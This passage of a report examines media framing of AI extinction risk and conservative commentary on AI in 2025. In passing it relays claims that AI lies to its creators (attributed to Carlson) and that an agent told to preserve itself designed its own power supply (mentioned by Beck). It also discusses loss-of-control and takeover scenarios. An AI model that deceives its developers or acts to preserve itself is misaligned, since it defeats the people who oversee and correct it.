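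Marc Andreessen used the race frame in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, arguing that the greatest risk was that China would come to dominate AI. The Fox News poll question about staying ahead of China used the same frame.

The science-fiction frame can appear even in an announcement of academic work. In February 2026, a notice from the Swiss research institute Human-IST, *AI going rogue?* (2026), described fears of extinction as "once confined to science fiction". The phrase can imply either that the fears are now taken seriously or that they are still associated with fiction. Researchers at the University of Malaga tried to measure a similar frame in *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024). They built an index of how far headlines in European and American newspapers presented AI as a kind of alien that acts independently of humans and whose workings nobody can see.

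The Washington Post used the cult frame in a July 2023 article on how elite universities such as Stanford "became fixated on the AI apocalypse". It quoted critics who said the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". A week earlier, the science journal Nature had combined the last two frames in an editorial. The journal told readers in the headline to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today, and added in the text that the image of an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms.

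Four of the six frames treat the warnings, or at least people's willingness to believe them, as the problem. An article that uses one of these frames can discuss extinction at length without assessing how likely it is.

Another study, described in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), found four narratives in AI news: existential risk, immediate societal risks, a balance of risks, and effective accelerationism, which favours building AI as fast as possible. These categories leave out the cult and marketing frames because they are based on how articles portray AI rather than how they portray the people who warn about it.

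### The comparison with a cult

The cult frame is mainly a claim about the people who believe in the risk, and it has little to do with the religious arguments that some conservatives make against AI. The Washington Post article called extinction a "purely hypothetical risk" that came from thought experiments "at the fringes of tech culture", and the critics it cited said that believers obsess over one kind of catastrophe and ignore many others.

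The comparison has some basis. Tim Harford pointed out about p(doom) that nobody could check a forecast of extinction that came true, and the same is true of prophecies of the end of the world. The critics also have some support from Bareis and colleagues, who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. According to the Human-IST summary, they found bold and often unsubstantiated claims, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points.

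But unsubstantiated claims are common in forecasts of all kinds, including economic ones, and don't make a research field a religion. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price objects to the suggestion that only fringe figures hold these fears. He cites Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer science professor who gave the BBC's prestigious Reith Lectures in 2021. Russell's standing makes "fringe" a poor description, though it doesn't show that the danger is real. Price also thinks that attacks on the character of people who raise an alarm are mostly irrelevant, and that decision-makers should ignore them unless they bear on the quality of the advice. By that standard, the gaps that Bareis and colleagues found are a much better objection than any resemblance to a religion.

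### What content analyses have counted

The broadest count of how often the news talks about extinction comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected English-language articles published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out those that reported a negative effect of AI, which left 16,312. The model then sorted the effects into categories, and several could apply to one article.

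| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Among articles that mentioned a negative effect of AI, about one in fourteen mentioned an existential risk. The rate was slightly lower in North America, at 6.7%. The researchers had started with 42,853 articles on AI, and just under 3% of those mentioned existential risk. Their category was also wider than extinction. It included AI systems with goals contrary to human interests and losses of control that lead to war.

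The count is approximate. Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 effects by hand and agreed almost perfectly, but GPT-4o did noticeably worse, and about 15% of its labels in that sample were plainly wrong. The researchers kept only the categories in which the model found at least 70% of the cases the humans had found. Their software also could not read most articles behind paywalls, so the sample leans towards free news sites. Still, the error would have to be very large for a theme counted at 7% to be dominant.

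Conservative outlets gave existential risk somewhat more attention well before the warnings of 2025. Worldwide, it appeared in 9.1% of articles from outlets that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check classes as right-biased, compared with 6.8% for left-biased ones. American outlets also differed in what they meant by an unsafe AI system. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos sorted 7,893 American articles using a different list of risks. In the category for safety failures and limitations, right-biased outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control over civilisation, while left-biased outlets concentrated on systems that work badly, such as a chatbot whose safeguards break easily.

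The researchers illustrate this contrast with examples rather than counts, and only about 460 of the articles came from right-biased outlets. A different complaint, misuse of AI, appeared in 43.1% of those outlets' articles. The researchers' examples include fears that the government would use AI to push a left-wing agenda or suppress conservative speech.

According to *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Fast and Horvitz reviewed thirty years of AI coverage in the New York Times and found growing concern about losing control of AI, along with hopes for its use in medicine. Vicsek and colleagues had three graduate students code 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal in the year to June 2022. The tone was mostly cautious, and the articles dealt more with everyday uses and current effects than with speculative futures. The study covers a calmer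 period, before the release of ChatGPT brought a sharp surge in AI coverage in 2023.

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) asked whether American and Canadian journalists are especially gloomy about AI. They took 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024, from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. For comparison, they added 4,000 articles from the same searches that were mainly about something else. They used two AI models to state the moral of each article and classify its tone as negative, neutral or positive.

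In North America, 33% of articles about AI were negative, compared with 13–15% in the other regions. But 41% of the North American comparison articles on other subjects were negative, so AI got somewhat gentler treatment. North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral, though the gap shrank to 5 points when Piper and Pearman compared articles with the same tone. They conclude that much of the caution reflects a general habit of negative reporting. This may slightly overstate the role of habit. A writer who thinks AI is dangerous will write an article that is both negative and cautionary, so adjusting for tone also removes some of the real concern.

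These studies count topics and tone much more often than frames. An article that mocks the idea of extinction may be counted in the same category as one that endorses it. None of the samples runs past October 2024, so they cannot show how coverage changed after the book by Yudkowsky and Soares or the conservative warnings of 2025.

### The distraction charge

The most common complaint about extinction talk is that it harms people who need help now. The argument has four steps:

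1. The public, journalists and lawmakers have limited attention for AI.
2. Warnings of extinction attract attention to a speculative danger.
3. They take that attention from harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation.
4. Those harms are real and people can reduce them, so the loss of attention leaves victims worse off.

The complaint is older than ChatGPT. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 who work on AI and its future. The interviewees thought the dominant stories showed AI as either a cure for everything or a menace, and that these extremes distracted people from what the technology could do at the time. They blamed the media, science-fiction writers and big technology companies. Chubb and colleagues note that they studied the experts' beliefs about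 these stories, not the stories themselves. For news at least, the belief looks exaggerated, given the 7% that Allaham and colleagues found.

Price disputes the argument with a different principle, "big bang, low bar", which holds that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. He compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's management had aimed for no more than 1 catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. Price argues that the bar for taking AI risk seriously should be far lower because eight billion lives are at stake. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on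 acceptable risk.

He therefore thinks the burden of proof falls on those who want to set the danger aside. He also thinks people can care about both kinds of risk, since any sensible regulation of AI would have to deal with both.

One objection is that this principle lets anybody demand attention by inventing a large enough catastrophe. Price agrees that this is a reasonable worry when the probabilities are tiny, but says the ones experts give for AI are far from tiny. His case therefore depends on those estimates, which vary enormously. It also leaves step 3 open, because Price grants that time and money are finite, and a danger can deserve attention and still draw it away from something else.

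Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, which means they recorded them beforehand so that they could not choose ones to fit the results.

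One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real news stories that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

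The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
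| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

If extinction talk distracted people from immediate harms, the last four rows should contain minus signs, but there is only one. It comes from the second study, in which people who had read about existential risk expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact. That result narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the third study, which had more participants, did not reproduce it. In the first study, the headlines raised concern about immediate harms, perhaps because any bad news about AI makes people more suspicious of it.

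In every group, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and rated AI as more capable of causing the immediate harms. This is consistent with YouGov's April 2026 poll, in which extinction ranked low among worries about AI.

So the experiments are strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms, but weaker evidence on the distraction charge as a whole. Participants rated each risk separately and could give them all high marks, whereas limited attention forces people to choose. Hoes and Gilardi included some ranking questions, but their test of distraction used the ratings. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from following the news for years.

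More importantly, the critics are often concerned about institutions. A parliamentary committee with one afternoon for AI may have to choose between discussing rogue superintelligence and biased hiring software, and a foundation may have to choose which to fund. An experiment on ordinary readers provides very little evidence about how either would choose.

### The marketing charge

Nature's editorial held that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two critics of the AI industry, attacked "end-of-humanity hype" in Scientific American the same year. Spelled out, the reasoning is roughly this:

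1. Anyone who says a product could end humanity is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful.
2. Investors and customers pay for power, so the warning is worth money to the company.
3. Fear of future machines also turns lawmakers away from rules for products already on sale.
4. Companies therefore have a motive to issue such warnings whether or not they are true, and the public should discount them.

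The science writer Adam Becker argues more broadly in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025) that Silicon Valley's grand visions of the future, including the frightening ones, lack good evidence and serve the ambitions of the billionaires who promote them.

Talk of AI's dangers can also make the technology sound important. After the attack on his home, Altman wrote that much criticism of the industry came from sincere concern about the "incredibly high stakes of this technology", according to Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026). The remark was conciliatory, but it also described OpenAI's products as enormously important, and a reader cannot separate the two.

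The second step needs more evidence than its supporters usually offer. Companies can advertise more easily by promising benefits. Vicsek and colleagues found a more positive tone in articles where only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools. If ordinary promotion already gets friendly coverage, it seems odd for companies to add that their product might kill people, although that warning may impress investors more than it impresses newspaper readers.

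The third step fits some warnings better than others. The Center for AI Safety's statement didn't mention regulation, whereas the pause letter asked for it. If companies hoped that talk of extinction would weaken public support for regulation, there is little evidence that it did. Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll found broad support for mandatory safety standards. The poll doesn't show what caused that support, and lawmakers may respond differently from voters.

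The charge that extinction warnings are bad-faith advertising can apply only to people who profit. Hinton no longer works at Google, and the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would destroy the market they are supposedly advertising. Critics can answer that such people help the companies without meaning to. They may be right, but they would then be dropping the accusation of bad faith and making only a claim about effects, which nobody has measured very well.

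The charge is strongest against executives who warn about AI while they sell it, but their warnings can be both sincere and good for business. A pharmaceutical company that warns of an epidemic stands to profit from selling the vaccine, but people still need to know whether the epidemic is coming.

### The incitement charge

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, according to prosecutors, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. He then went to OpenAI's headquarters and tried to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested him there with kerosene, a lighter and a document that referred to "our impending extinction" and appeared to list the names of other AI executives.

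He faced federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm (HSToday, *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home*, 2026) and a state charge of attempted murder. Within three days of the firebombing, someone fired a gun at the house. Fortune (2026) reported that the authorities attributed the first attack to hatred of AI, but it gave no official motive for the second.

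Two days after the firebombing, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI and a technology investor, wrote that "doomers" should take a serious look at "what they have helped incite". Condemning the attack was not enough, he added, in a passage that The Verge quoted at greater length, because it was "the logical outcome" of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The website Dossier argued that the most important question was which ideas had made the attack seem reasonable. Industry campaigns against "doomers" have since had a vivid example to point to. The argument goes like this:

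1. Campaigners tell the public that a handful of known companies may well kill everyone.
2. Somebody who believes this can see violence against those companies as self-defence.
3. In a large enough audience, somebody will.
4. Campaigners can foresee this, so they share responsibility when it happens.

This is a moral accusation. Under American law, incitement requires speech that aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it, and a book calling for an international treaty falls far short of that standard.

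The first step applies to more people than Krishnan named. Several X users replied that AI executives had themselves said the technology could cause disaster, and The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that Altman was one of those executives. If predicting catastrophe makes a speaker responsible for the attack, then Altman, its victim, shares the responsibility, and few people would accept that.

Most campaigners reject the second step on practical grounds. Killing one executive would leave his company, its competitors and every foreign laboratory in place, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to act together. This is a good reason to think violence would fail, but it may not deter a frightened person who has stopped weighing consequences.

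The alleged document is evidence that a belief that AI threatens extinction mattered to the suspect, but it doesn't show where he got the belief or what he would have done without it. Anger about AI has other sources. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had backed a local data centre, and Gibson found a note reading "No data centers" under his doormat. The police did not announce a motive. Princeton researchers who track political violence counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. Complaints in these disputes are usually about electricity bills and noise. Robert Pape, a University of Chicago political scientist, has also found that Americans in general are becoming more tolerant of violence against officials and corporations.

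Much of the argument over the fourth step concerned PauseAI, an international protest group that wants a halt to the development of advanced AI. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, described how such groups faced questions after the attack. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) confirmed that the suspect had joined the group's public Discord server about two years earlier. He had posted 34 messages there. None was an explicit call to violence, though moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI said he had attended no events and had "no role" in the group.

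Garry's List, a website hostile to the campaigners, gave a more damaging account. It said the suspect had held six "community roles" on the server and had written there in December that it was "time to actually act". It also accused moderators of deleting another member's warning about violent rhetoric. The accounts may conflict partly over the word "role", which on Discord often means just a label attached to a user's name. The two sides also disagree about what happened to the suspect's messages. Garry's List said PauseAI had deleted them after the attack. PauseAI said a moderator had begun to remove them as a routine part of banning him, but stopped when colleagues saw that investigators might need them.

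PauseAI argues that organised protest makes violence less likely, because frightened people who find no peaceful way to act may end up acting alone. That is plausible, but such a group could also make frightened people more afraid by bringing them together, and one case is not enough to show which view is right. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI, thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attack. But he accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, and he wanted campaigners to work continually to prevent radicalisation.

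## What conservative commentators said about AI in 2025

Scientists, campaigners and AI executives gave most of the warnings that drew these accusations, but in 2025 several well-known figures on the American right gave similar ones. In October, Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in signing a call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Most of what the populist right's leading voices said about AI that year, however, concerned dangers other than extinction, such as lost jobs, harm to children and the religious ambitions of Silicon Valley. Beck and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson had made their plainest remarks about extinction in the spring of 2024.

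### What counts as an extinction warning

An extinction warning is a statement that AI could cause the death of every human being, whether it acts on its own or somebody uses it as a weapon. The speaker has to sincerely present this as a real possibility, so jokes, figures of speech and reports of what other people think don't count. The speaker doesn't have to call extinction likely or estimate its probability.

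Most conservative warnings about AI describe outcomes other than extinction. A senator who predicts that self-driving trucks will put millions of drivers out of work is warning about unemployment. Other warnings concern chatbots that harm children or governments that use AI to watch their citizens. Someone who calls AI a blasphemy is making a claim about sin, even if they consider it worse than death.

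Warnings about loss of control are harder to classify. A commentator who says that nobody will be able to control a superintelligent system has warned of an existential risk at most, because people could lose control of AI and survive. Many listeners will imagine extinction, even though the commentator didn't mention it.

Talk of "replacing" humanity is ambiguous too. Opponents of transhumanism often accuse technologists of wanting to end the human race. Some mean that people will merge with machines or redesign their own genes, which wouldn't require anyone to die. Others mean that humans will die out and machines will take their place. Readers have to judge from context which meaning a speaker intends, and the context is sometimes unclear.

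The test covers only people's public statements, and they may have believed more than they said. It also doesn't count a host who lets a guest give the warning.

### "War Room" from January to June

Bannon was chief strategist in Donald Trump's first White House and now hosts "War Room", a political programme live-streamed for 22 hours a week. He was attacking the technology industry's ambitions long before 2025. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media and is clearly critical of Bannon, collected clips from February 2021 in *Steve Bannon's latest crackpot theory* (2021). Bannon called transhumanism "a religion of the technocratic elite", said its members wanted eternal life, and promised to show viewers how it connected to the origins of the coronavirus. One of his guests, the head of the social network Gab, warned that Silicon Valley planned to put chips in people's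 brains. These broadcasts were about the control and alteration of human beings rather than their extinction by AI.

Around the same period, Bannon hired Joe Allen as the programme's transhumanism editor. Allen told the podcast Hearts of Oak that Bannon had contacted him after he wrote an article for The Federalist, a conservative magazine, about the transhumanist hope of uploading the mind to a computer. Allen discussed his book *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* in The Federalist Radio Hour's *Joe Allen On The 'Dark Aeon' Of Transhumanism* (2023).

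Allen defines transhumanism as a "great merger" of humankind with machines, although that subtitle sounds like an extinction warning. Academy of Ideas quotes the definition in *The Darkside of AI*, a video essay from February 2025. *The Darkside of AI* argues that if AI enthusiasts get what they dream of, the result could be human extinction or a technological dystopia. The essay therefore passes the test, but the claim is Academy of Ideas' and not Allen's.

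At the start of 2025, Bannon was mainly focused on technology issues other than AI. Inskeep (2025), in *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*, interviewed him for NPR on 17 January, three days before Trump's inauguration. Bannon complained about Silicon Valley "oligarchs", visas for skilled foreign workers, and what he called "techno-feudalism". He had recently called Elon Musk "evil" in an argument over the visas. AI did not come up in the published interview, although the heads of several companies that build it were about to be seated behind Trump at the inauguration.

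On 16 April, Pageau (2025) published *Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*, a conversation with Allen about AI in warfare, Musk, the giant Stargate data-centre project and what the host called "the myth of the disembodied mind". The conversation returned to the themes of Allen's *Dark Aeon* and applied them to recent news.

By June, Bannon was describing AI in apocalyptic terms. Salon quoted a recent episode of his show in which he called Dario Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman "the four horsemen of the apocalypse", though he named only three. He said that AI would bring "the most fundamental radical transformation in all human history", that the people in charge of it were irresponsible men who wanted eternal life, money and power, and that "it must be stopped".

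Allen told Salon that he didn't think Bannon meant the horsemen literally. In the Book of Revelation they bring war, famine and death, so a listener could reasonably take the reference as a warning that many people will die. Allen thought Bannon was much more literal when he called transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit. Bannon's demand to stop the technology departed more from his earlier position, because in 2021 he had urged his audience to withdraw from an economy run by the people building it, not to halt their work.

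Allen also described the range of opinion on the right. He said people such as the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones, at one end, take the singularity (the point at which AI improves itself faster than anyone can follow) "entirely too seriously", while "normie-con" types, at the other, neither know nor care. He saw large numbers of traditional Christians, Jews and Muslims in between who felt "enormous apprehension". He evidently did not want listeners to confuse his position with Jones's.

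Allen brought the extinction argument to conservatives through other people. By early September he had interviewed Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about it. The audience heard the case from someone who holds it without reservation, and interviewing him did not commit Allen to it.

### The fight over state AI laws

While Bannon was denouncing AI executives, Republicans in Congress were trying to protect their companies from state regulation. On 22 May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill, which he called the One Big Beautiful Bill. It contained a section of about 450 words that barred states from enforcing any law restricting AI for ten years, according to PolitiFact. Unusually for preemption, the section blocked state laws without putting federal rules in their place. Supporters said a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation and help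 China.

Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia and then one of Trump's most prominent allies, had voted for the bill. On 3 June she wrote on X that she had not known about the section, which was on pages 278 and 279, and would have voted no if she had. Democrats pointed out that reading bills was her job. The bill had passed by a single vote (Washington Examiner, 2025), so hers could have defeated it.

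Greene called the section a violation of states' rights. She also wrote that "we have no idea" what AI would be capable of in ten years, so restricting the states was potentially dangerous. Her second reason resembles the AI safety movement's argument that a technology should not go unrestricted when even experts cannot predict its abilities, though she didn't describe a catastrophe.

She came closer at a House committee hearing two days later. FOX 10 Phoenix's *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) covered her promise to vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the section still in it. Along with jobs and property rights, she brought up Skynet, the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. The reference shows that she had killer machines in mind, or expected her audience to. But a film reference in a speech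 about federalism is weak evidence that she believed AI might kill everyone, and her stated objections don't depend on that belief.

The Senate commerce committee rewrote the section so that states could still regulate AI but would risk losing federal money if they did. The committee's text of 5 June tied the ten-year period to $500 million in new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The change did little to reduce the opposition. The opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

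Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the Republican resistance in the Senate to the moratorium on state AI laws. Blackburn argued that it would undermine state protections for children online and for consumers' privacy. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) notes that Tennessee, for example, might have had to stop enforcing its laws on AI deepfakes and on AI in education.

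Blackburn was also willing to negotiate. On the last weekend of June she agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted certain kinds of state law. Someone who feared that unregulated AI might kill everyone within a decade would hardly have accepted those terms. But by Monday she had abandoned the deal, and *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* (Gross, 2025) reported that she was now sponsoring an amendment to remove the whole section. Her co-sponsor was Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee.

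The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 early on Tuesday 1 July, during an all-night session of votes on dozens of proposals. Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) noted that Republicans controlled the chamber. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the vote a loss for the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, and for Microsoft and Meta, which had made the moratorium a top priority.

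Campaigners have reason to remember the vote, since the populist right helped defeat the technology companies on a measure the House had already passed. But the 99-1 margin is a misleading measure of alarm about AI. Once the compromise collapsed, the moratorium was certain to fall, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Not everyone who voted against it wanted to slow AI down, either. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell spoke about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, and hoped the result would lead to a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership". Neither her case nor Blackburn's depended on superintelligence being possible.

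### Glenn Beck

On 9 July, eight days after the vote, Musk's company xAI released a model called Grok 4. Beck, a radio host who founded the conservative media company TheBlaze, told his audience that this was not a typical product launch and demanded "everyone's full attention".

Beck's explanation was more technical than Bannon's. According to TheBlaze's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025), he described three stages: narrow AI, which does particular tasks; artificial general intelligence, which can do any intellectual task a person can; and superintelligence. He said that once developers reached the second stage, the step to the third "could be overnight". He called Grok 4 "like an alien life form" and said that nobody could predict how it would see people "when we are ants to its intellect". He also said that this was "the last year that we have before things get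 really weird".

Some of the evidence was poor. Beck said that Grok 4 scored 100% on any test in any field, but he contradicted this by citing its score of 16.2% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles meant to measure progress toward general intelligence. He also presented Musk's predictions about new materials and new laws of physics as though they were results. His broadcast fits the marketing charge rather well, since it combined a warning about a product with extravagant praise for it.

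Beck warned about superintelligence and, by implication, loss of control, but his remarks do not meet the test for an extinction warning. His comparison to ants hints at something terrible, since people who step on ants rarely think about it, but he went no further than the hint and said that the machine's attitude to people was unknown.

Beck had been more explicit the year before. In May 2024 Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that he was worried about AI taking over. In a commentary for TheBlaze, Beck wrote that Hinton gave even odds of a takeover within twenty years and called AI an "extinction-level threat". Beck then asked readers whether they wanted to accept a 50%, 10% or even 1% chance that AI would make humanity extinct, and whether the convenience of AI was worth that risk.

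Beck's commentary counts as a warning about extinction because he named extinction, treated it as a real possibility and argued from it. He attributed to Hinton a 50% chance of AI taking over, but then treated it as a 50% chance that everyone dies, which is a common mistake in discussions of p(doom). The rest of his commentary is wilder. He wrote that AI would hide in every chip, so a single surviving refrigerator in Malaysia could spread it around the world again, and that a solar flare that knocked out all electronics might therefore be a blessing.

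Beck's interest in AI began well before 2025. In November 2012 he hosted the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil on his television show (*Glenn sits down with renowned futurist Ray Kurzweil*, 2012). Kurzweil expects a singularity in 2045 and looks forward to it. Beck took the forecast seriously and was both enthusiastic and uneasy about it. In *What happens when machine overtakes man*, Weingarten (2013) quotes Beck as saying there was "nothing to fear as long as we are in control". Beck insisted that the answer "cannot be regulation" and recommended ethics, community and decency instead.

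Beck had believed for over a decade that machines would soon surpass people, and he had grown much more frightened of this over that time. By 16 May 2024 he was saying, in TheBlaze's *Glenn Beck* (2024), that "true slavery" might be five years away. His alarm in July 2025 continued that trend, but his view of the remedy changed that year, as his signature in October would show.

Some of Beck's warnings were about surveillance rather than machines that escape control. In a commentary on Stargate for The Glenn Beck Program, which looked ahead to 2026, he told listeners that the project was "about controlling you" and predicted that AI assistants would make people dependent and easy to watch. He also mentioned an AI agent that had supposedly begun to design its own electricity supply after being told to preserve itself, but he put more emphasis on surveillance. He acknowledged that Trump wanted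 America to reach artificial general intelligence before China. Since then, Beck has become more categorical about whether people can control AI. In TheBlaze's *Glenn Beck* (2026), an interview from May 2026, he said that people would never be able to control superintelligence and that any safeguard would be "a baby gate".

### Tucker Carlson

Carlson, who left Fox News in 2023 and now runs his own interview show, is the hardest of these figures to place in 2025 because his most famous statement about AI came in April 2024, on Joe Rogan's podcast. Rogan had compared humanity to a caterpillar that spins a cocoon without knowing why, and said that digital life would emerge from it. Mind Matters' *Joe Rogan Spins Bizarre Take on Evolution and AI* (2024) criticised Rogan for suggesting that AI could become a god.

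Tucker Carlson didn't believe AI would be a god, though he expected people to worship it as one. He thought it would probably "get away from us" and end up controlling its makers. All Israel News' *'People will worship AI as a god,' Tucker Carlson warns* quotes his conclusion: "If it's bad for people, we should strangle it in its crib". He asked why nobody blew up the data centres, and why people were standing by if they truly expected AI to "extinguish the human race" or enslave it.

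Carlson raised extinction only conditionally, arguing that anyone who believes AI will destroy or enslave humanity must want to stop it at once. A person could say this without holding that belief. He did commit himself to the claim about loss of control. His remarks therefore meet the test only in part, and he made them at least eight months before 2025, when conservative warnings about AI are supposed to have begun.

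Two other appearances by Carlson are hard to date. According to Sportskeeda, he told the podcaster Shawn Ryan that, from what people in the industry had told him, AI was "already at this point beyond human control" and was lying to its creators. Ryan disagreed with him about the idea that AI would develop a consciousness and make decisions for people. Rude Vulture's *Tucker Carlson Warns AI Will Eliminate Jobs* reports that his main concern on the All-In podcast, whose hosts are technology investors, was the power AI gives governments over their citizens. He seems to emphasize different fears in different conversations, and neither appearance is good evidence that he changed his mind in 2025.

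### The National Conservatism conference

National Conservatism, or NatCon, is an annual conference where politicians, writers and officials of the nationalist right try out ideas. JD Vance spoke there before he became vice president. Earlier conferences discussed technology mainly in terms of censorship, economic concentration and effects on American culture, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025). At the fifth, in Washington in early September 2025, two breakout sessions and several main-stage speeches were about AI.

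Rachel Bovard, one of the organisers, set the tone at the opening by declaring that there was "no such thing as a transhuman conservatism". *The right's looming war over AI*, a column from the Christian news organisation WORLD, contrasted the mood with a White House dinner that Trump gave for two dozen technology leaders on 4 September. At the dinner, Altman thanked Trump for being so favourable to business and innovation.

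The only clear extinction warning came from Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico. In a session called "AI and the American Soul", he listed what national conservatives stood to lose to superintelligence: education, work, marriage, religion and, before any of these, the survival of the species. He said that superintelligent systems nobody could understand or control might exterminate humanity, and he put the probability at well over 50%. He compared developing superintelligence to playing Russian roulette with the whole species.

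Miller spent only a few minutes on extinction. He said many people seem oddly unconcerned when he talks about it because they find it too speculative or too distant, so he would describe what would happen if humanity survived and the industry's best case came true. The rest of his speech covered mass unemployment, AI girlfriends, left-wing AI tutors and a godless "sand-god" made of silicon. Although he was the speaker most convinced of the danger, he evidently judged that this audience would respond better to other arguments.

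He ended by asking for a worldwide shutdown of superintelligence development, enforced by treaties, and a campaign to stigmatise the people involved. He called them "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith", a line that several reports quoted. He slightly overstated some facts. For example, he said that every head of a major AI company had warned of extinction, but Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement.

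Miller is a conservative who had followed AI for 35 years and had spoken about its dangers for about ten, much of that time among people in the AI safety movement. He came to the conference to find new allies for the cause. His speech is evidence that organisers on the nationalist right were willing to give the extinction argument a platform, but it is much weaker evidence about whether their own leaders had come to believe it.

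Later that day Miller took the microphone at another panel and told Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir, that the AI industry shared almost no beliefs with national conservatism. The Verge opened its report with this scene, and the Institute for Family Studies reprinted that opening under The Verge's headline, *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025). "Holy war" is the reporter's phrase. Miller's prepared speech doesn't use it, though it contains plenty of religious language.

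The other AI session, "Tech and the Future of the Family", was calmer. Michael Toscano and Clare Morell, who campaign for children's safety online, appeared with Tim Estes, the founder of an AI company, and Dean Ball, the lead author of the White House's AI Action Plan. Estes called the AI companies' business model an "unprecedented threat" to the human person. Ball expected a bright future but called it fragile, and said a tiny error could send the country down "a deeply wrong path". Neither man mentioned extinction in these remarks, and Ball's could refer to almost any policy failure.

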